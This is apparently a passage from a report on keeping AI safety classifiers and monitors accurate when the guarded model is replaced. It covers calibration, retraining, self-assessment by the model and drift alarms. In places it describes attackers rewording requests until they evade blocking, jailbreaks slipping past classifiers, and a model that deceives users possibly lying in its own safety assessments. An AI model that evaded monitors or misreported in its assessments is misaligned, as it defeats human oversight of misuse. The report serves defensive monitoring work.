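| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

Temperature scaling helped eight of the nine classifiers on answers, but by at most 3.3 points. It made MD-Judge, the best calibrated of them, worse. Contextual calibration helped five of six classifiers on prompts but harmed seven of nine on answers, so it is a poor choice for classifying answers. Neither method brought any classifier's average error below 10%.

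The gains from temperature scaling may be low because Liu and colleagues chose the temperature, T, on one small set of prompts, XSTest, and used that value for everything else. An operator with labelled answers from the new model can fit T on those. A T fitted to the old model may not suit the new one, since Llama Guard's calibration error was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from another model, Solar, though both sets of answers were small.

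### A case in which no threshold works

Suppose a company runs a chemistry tutor and allows its response classifier to flag at most 1% of harmless answers and miss at most 12% of harmful ones. The classifier meets both limits on the old model. The successor discusses hazards at length in harmless answers, which raises their scores, and gives vaguer help in harmful ones, which lowers theirs. The company tests the classifier on 10,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful answers:

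| Classifier and threshold | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old threshold | 100 (1.0%) | 100 (10%) |
| Successor, old threshold | 340 (3.4%) | 250 (25%) |
| Successor, higher threshold | 100 (1.0%) | 430 (43%) |
| Successor, lower threshold | 930 (9.3%) | 120 (12%) |
| Successor, retrained classifier | 100 (1.0%) | 90 (9%) |

Raising the threshold brings the false-positive rate back to 1%, and users stop complaining. But the classifier then misses 43% of harmful answers, over four times as many as before. Lowering the threshold until the miss rate is acceptable blocks almost 10% of harmless answers, so the company has to retrain.

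The numbers in the first four rows come from a simple model in which both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. Some threshold meets both limits only if the two averages are at least

z_FPR + z_FNR = 2.33 + 1.17 = 3.50

standard deviations apart, where 2.33 and 1.17 are the points that a normal variable exceeds 1% and 12% of the time. The gap was 3.6 on the old model and is 2.5 on the successor. AUROC falls only from 0.99 to 0.96, which might not worry anyone who looked at nothing else.

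Before paying for new labels, the company should read some of the 430 missed answers. If most are in one language or were cut short by the software, a cheaper repair may still work. If most give partial help with a dangerous procedure, the classifier needs training examples of such answers. The retrained classifier's 9% miss rate must be measured on answers it was not trained on. With 1,000 of them, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is about 10.5%, which is within the company's limit.

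### Further training or full retraining

In further training, the operator starts from the classifier's existing weights and trains it a little more on labelled answers from the successor. This suits a case like the tutor's, where the policy is the same and the classifier only has to learn a new way of writing. The new examples should be mixed with old ones, because a classifier trained on one kind of text may get worse at others. Piao and colleagues saw this when they trained an image classifier on a single policy. Pham and colleagues instead trained on a mixture, and were able to add agents' records while losing almost no chat performance.

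Full retraining starts again from a general language model. The operator needs it when the old classifier's architecture is too limited, for instance because it has no image encoder or can read only 512 tokens. It may also be simpler after a major policy revision, when many old labels are wrong and further training would have to undo what the classifier learned from them.

Either way, the retrained classifier needs a new threshold and another round of attack testing, since a jailbreak that failed against the old classifier may work against the new one. This can take more effort than the training. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack their system for more than 1,700 hours, and no attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

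### Cheaper training data

Retraining requires labelled harmful answers, which are scarce. For Constitutional Classifiers, their 2025 system, Sharma and colleagues reduced the need for them by having a language model write examples from a list of rules describing forbidden and permitted content. For example, one rule might forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals, while another permits questions about household cleaners. Each example gets its label from the rule used to generate it.

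When a more capable successor makes a new harm possible, the operator can write another rule and generate examples before any real cases occur. If only the style has changed, the operator can keep the rules and give samples of the successor's writing to the model that generates the examples.

Labels from rules can be wrong because the generating model may not write what the rule calls for. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong had GPT-4o paraphrase harmful prompts, read 50 of the results and found that about 14% to 20% were refusals. A classifier trained on such data learns that polite refusals are harmful. People should therefore read a sample of the generated texts, and the final test should use the successor's real answers.

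Training a classifier on answers from many models may make the next model change less disruptive. In the earlier section on style, the phrase "Sure, here is" opened 80% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones, so it multiplied the odds of harm by 16. Suppose the classifier instead trains on ten models, nine of which open only 10% of their harmful answers that way. The phrase then opens 17% of all harmful answers and multiplies the odds by 3.4. If the next model drops the phrase, an answer whose content alone gives 2-to-1 odds of harm scores about 64%, compared with 30% from the classifier trained on one model.

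Some evidence suggests that training a classifier on answers from several models improves its performance. The classifiers trained this way did best in Liu and colleagues' comparison, but they differed from the others in too many ways to attribute their results to the variety of models alone. A fair test would train one classifier on 10,000 answers from a single model and another on 1,000 answers from each of ten models, then test both on answers from an eleventh.

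### Letting the guarded model judge its own conversations

Anthropic has tried a different approach, in which the classifier changes along with the model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each conversation just after it responds. The system adds a short hidden instruction, and Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a one-sentence explanation.

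On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier. If that classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations, self-assessment could catch from 70% to 80% of them.

The method needs little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and keeps the intermediate results in memory. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, the assessment takes about ten tokens and adds less than 2% to computing costs. According to the same report, a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct formatting, correct labels and a priority score close to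 Mythos Preview's.

Self-assessment should handle new languages and media better than a fixed text classifier can, since the assessor can interpret any input the guarded model can. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, self-assessment still caught nearly the same share of those cases, including over 80% of the fraud. An operator can also change the policy through the instruction. In one test, adding a note that a user had permission to look for flaws in a particular piece of software led Claude to allow that work while still flagging attacks on other targets.

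However, its accuracy depends heavily on the guarded model. Across four model sizes, the share of violations caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. This fits the argument in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* that spotting misuse is a capability that stronger models have more of. An operator who switches to a smaller, cheaper model could therefore lose most of the protection.

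Whatever deceives a model may also affect its self-assessment. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small external classifier understands less but is isolated from the jailbreak that worked on the main model. A model that deceives users in its answers could also lie in its assessments, and the assessor inherits any blind spots of the model it learned from. O'Shei recommends keeping separate controls alongside self-assessment.

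When Anthropic tried using self-assessment to block requests, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes this to the feedback attackers get from blocking, which lets them reword a request until it passes. Rather than rely on self-assessment for blocking, the company groups the flags by organisation each night and sends accounts with several serious ones to its safety team. This once uncovered more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse from a single customer. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has found large-scale misuse other methods missed, and that the company has used it to improve its other classifiers.

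For someone deciding whether to retrain, the main drawback of using the guarded model as its own safety classifier is that an update changes both at once. If the number of flags halves after an update, either misuse has fallen or the new model is worse at recognising it. The operator can tell which by having each new model assess the same stored, labelled conversations. Running a separate classifier that stays the same across updates provides a second check.

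### Alarms in the first weeks

No test set covers everything that users will ask of a new model, so the operator should watch the classifier closely after the switch. Leong's paper studied alarms that need no labels. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference set and computes

D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.5 but only 75% of the latest scores are, D is at least 0.15. An alarm goes off when D passes a limit.

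Leong ran this monitor on 800 simulated streams of prompts, using four classifiers. Each stream switched from 500 harmless prompts to 300 prompts that were mostly harmful. In 86.8% of the streams, the alarm went off after the switch and stayed silent on a matching stream with no switch. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm took about 40 prompts on average to go off.

That test was easy because almost everything changed at once. In a simulation where only part of the traffic was new material, the monitor detected it reliably only when it made up at least 20% of the traffic. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts.

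A score alarm is least reliable for the most serious error, a harmful item with a low score. Leong tested one with 22 attacks that had been effective against a classifier, most of which had scored about 0.01. The alarm missed them in 38 of 40 runs because their scores looked like those of harmless prompts. Comparing two classifiers works better for these errors. In another test, Llama Guard flagged 37 of 49 attacks that the first classifier had scored as safe. During the first weeks, an operator can run a second classifier and have people label the items on which the two disagree.

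False alarms are also common if the reference set is too narrow. When harmless traffic included code, creative writing and long conversations, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. After a model change, a response classifier's reference scores should come from the new model's answers. They should be collected only after the classifier has passed the replay test, or the monitor will treat a faulty classifier's scores as normal.

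It would be convenient if the system could correct itself after an alarm. Leong tested a method that gives each item a set of plausible labels (safe, unsafe, both or neither) and abstains unless exactly one remains. The set should include the correct label 90% of the time. After an alarm, the method gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new text, much like the reweighting described in the first section. These are the shares of sets that included the correct label when the new text consisted of paraphrased harmful prompts:

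| Classifier | Before the change | After | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

The correction barely helped three of the four classifiers. To choose the weights, the method trains a small model to distinguish old text from new, using the classifier's internal representation of each text. That representation contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, enough for the small model to separate the two groups perfectly. No old example then appears to resemble the new text, so they all get the same minimum weight.

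Compressing the representation to 32 numbers helped in a test with real jailbreak prompts, raising the share from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat this for the other kinds of change. The experiment was also harsh, because all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, whereas the method assumes that only the text changes. Still, the correction failed without warning, so people should respond to an alarm by labeling a fresh sample rather than letting it change the classifier's decisions automatically.

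A classifier that reasons before its verdict can run out of tokens and return nothing, and some software records that as an ordinary score. OpenAI's o3 needed a limit of about 46 tokens to return a valid score for half of a set of simple harmless prompts, and about 117 for harmful prompts with attack strings attached. With a limit of 16 tokens, it never returned a valid score. This fault is easy to catch, so an operator should count empty verdicts as failures and check whether they become more common with the new model.

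### What developers report at a release

Developers report changing safeguards when they change models, but give less detail about how they decide. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 covers three models of different sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, and describes safeguards adapted to each one's capabilities. The company treats all three as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so models in the same risk category evidently don't always get the same safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra explains that the company significantly strengthened its protections because this model was the first to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity.

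Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Fable 5 describes its classifiers as a new set that extends earlier work. Anthropic tested them before release. On a set of hacking tasks with no attempt to evade the safeguards, the classifiers kept the model from making any progress. An outside partner found that the system complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn cybersecurity requests, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak (one that works across nearly all harmful requests), although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

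These are good signs for the system as a whole, but they don't show whether Anthropic could have kept the old classifiers. The announcement gives no false-negative rate for the classifiers alone, so a reader can't separate their contribution from the model's own refusals in the partner's test. It also doesn't describe the training data or report how the previous classifiers performed on Fable 5. Readers would need that last result most to judge when a model change requires retraining.

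More is known about false alarms, partly because users notice them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that just after launch, Fable 5 handed the question "What is protein?" to a less capable model, though the question soon got a normal answer. According to Anthropic's description of its jailbreak framework, the company can adjust the safety margin mentioned in the first section. It also keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false alarms. An operator can copy this sequence by starting with a strict threshold, storing the flagged conversations and loosening the threshold as people label them.

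The next release shows why the operator should measure misses at the same time. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the updated safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. If a new model refuses fewer harmful requests, the number of harmful answers reaching users rises even if the classifier's miss rate stays the same.
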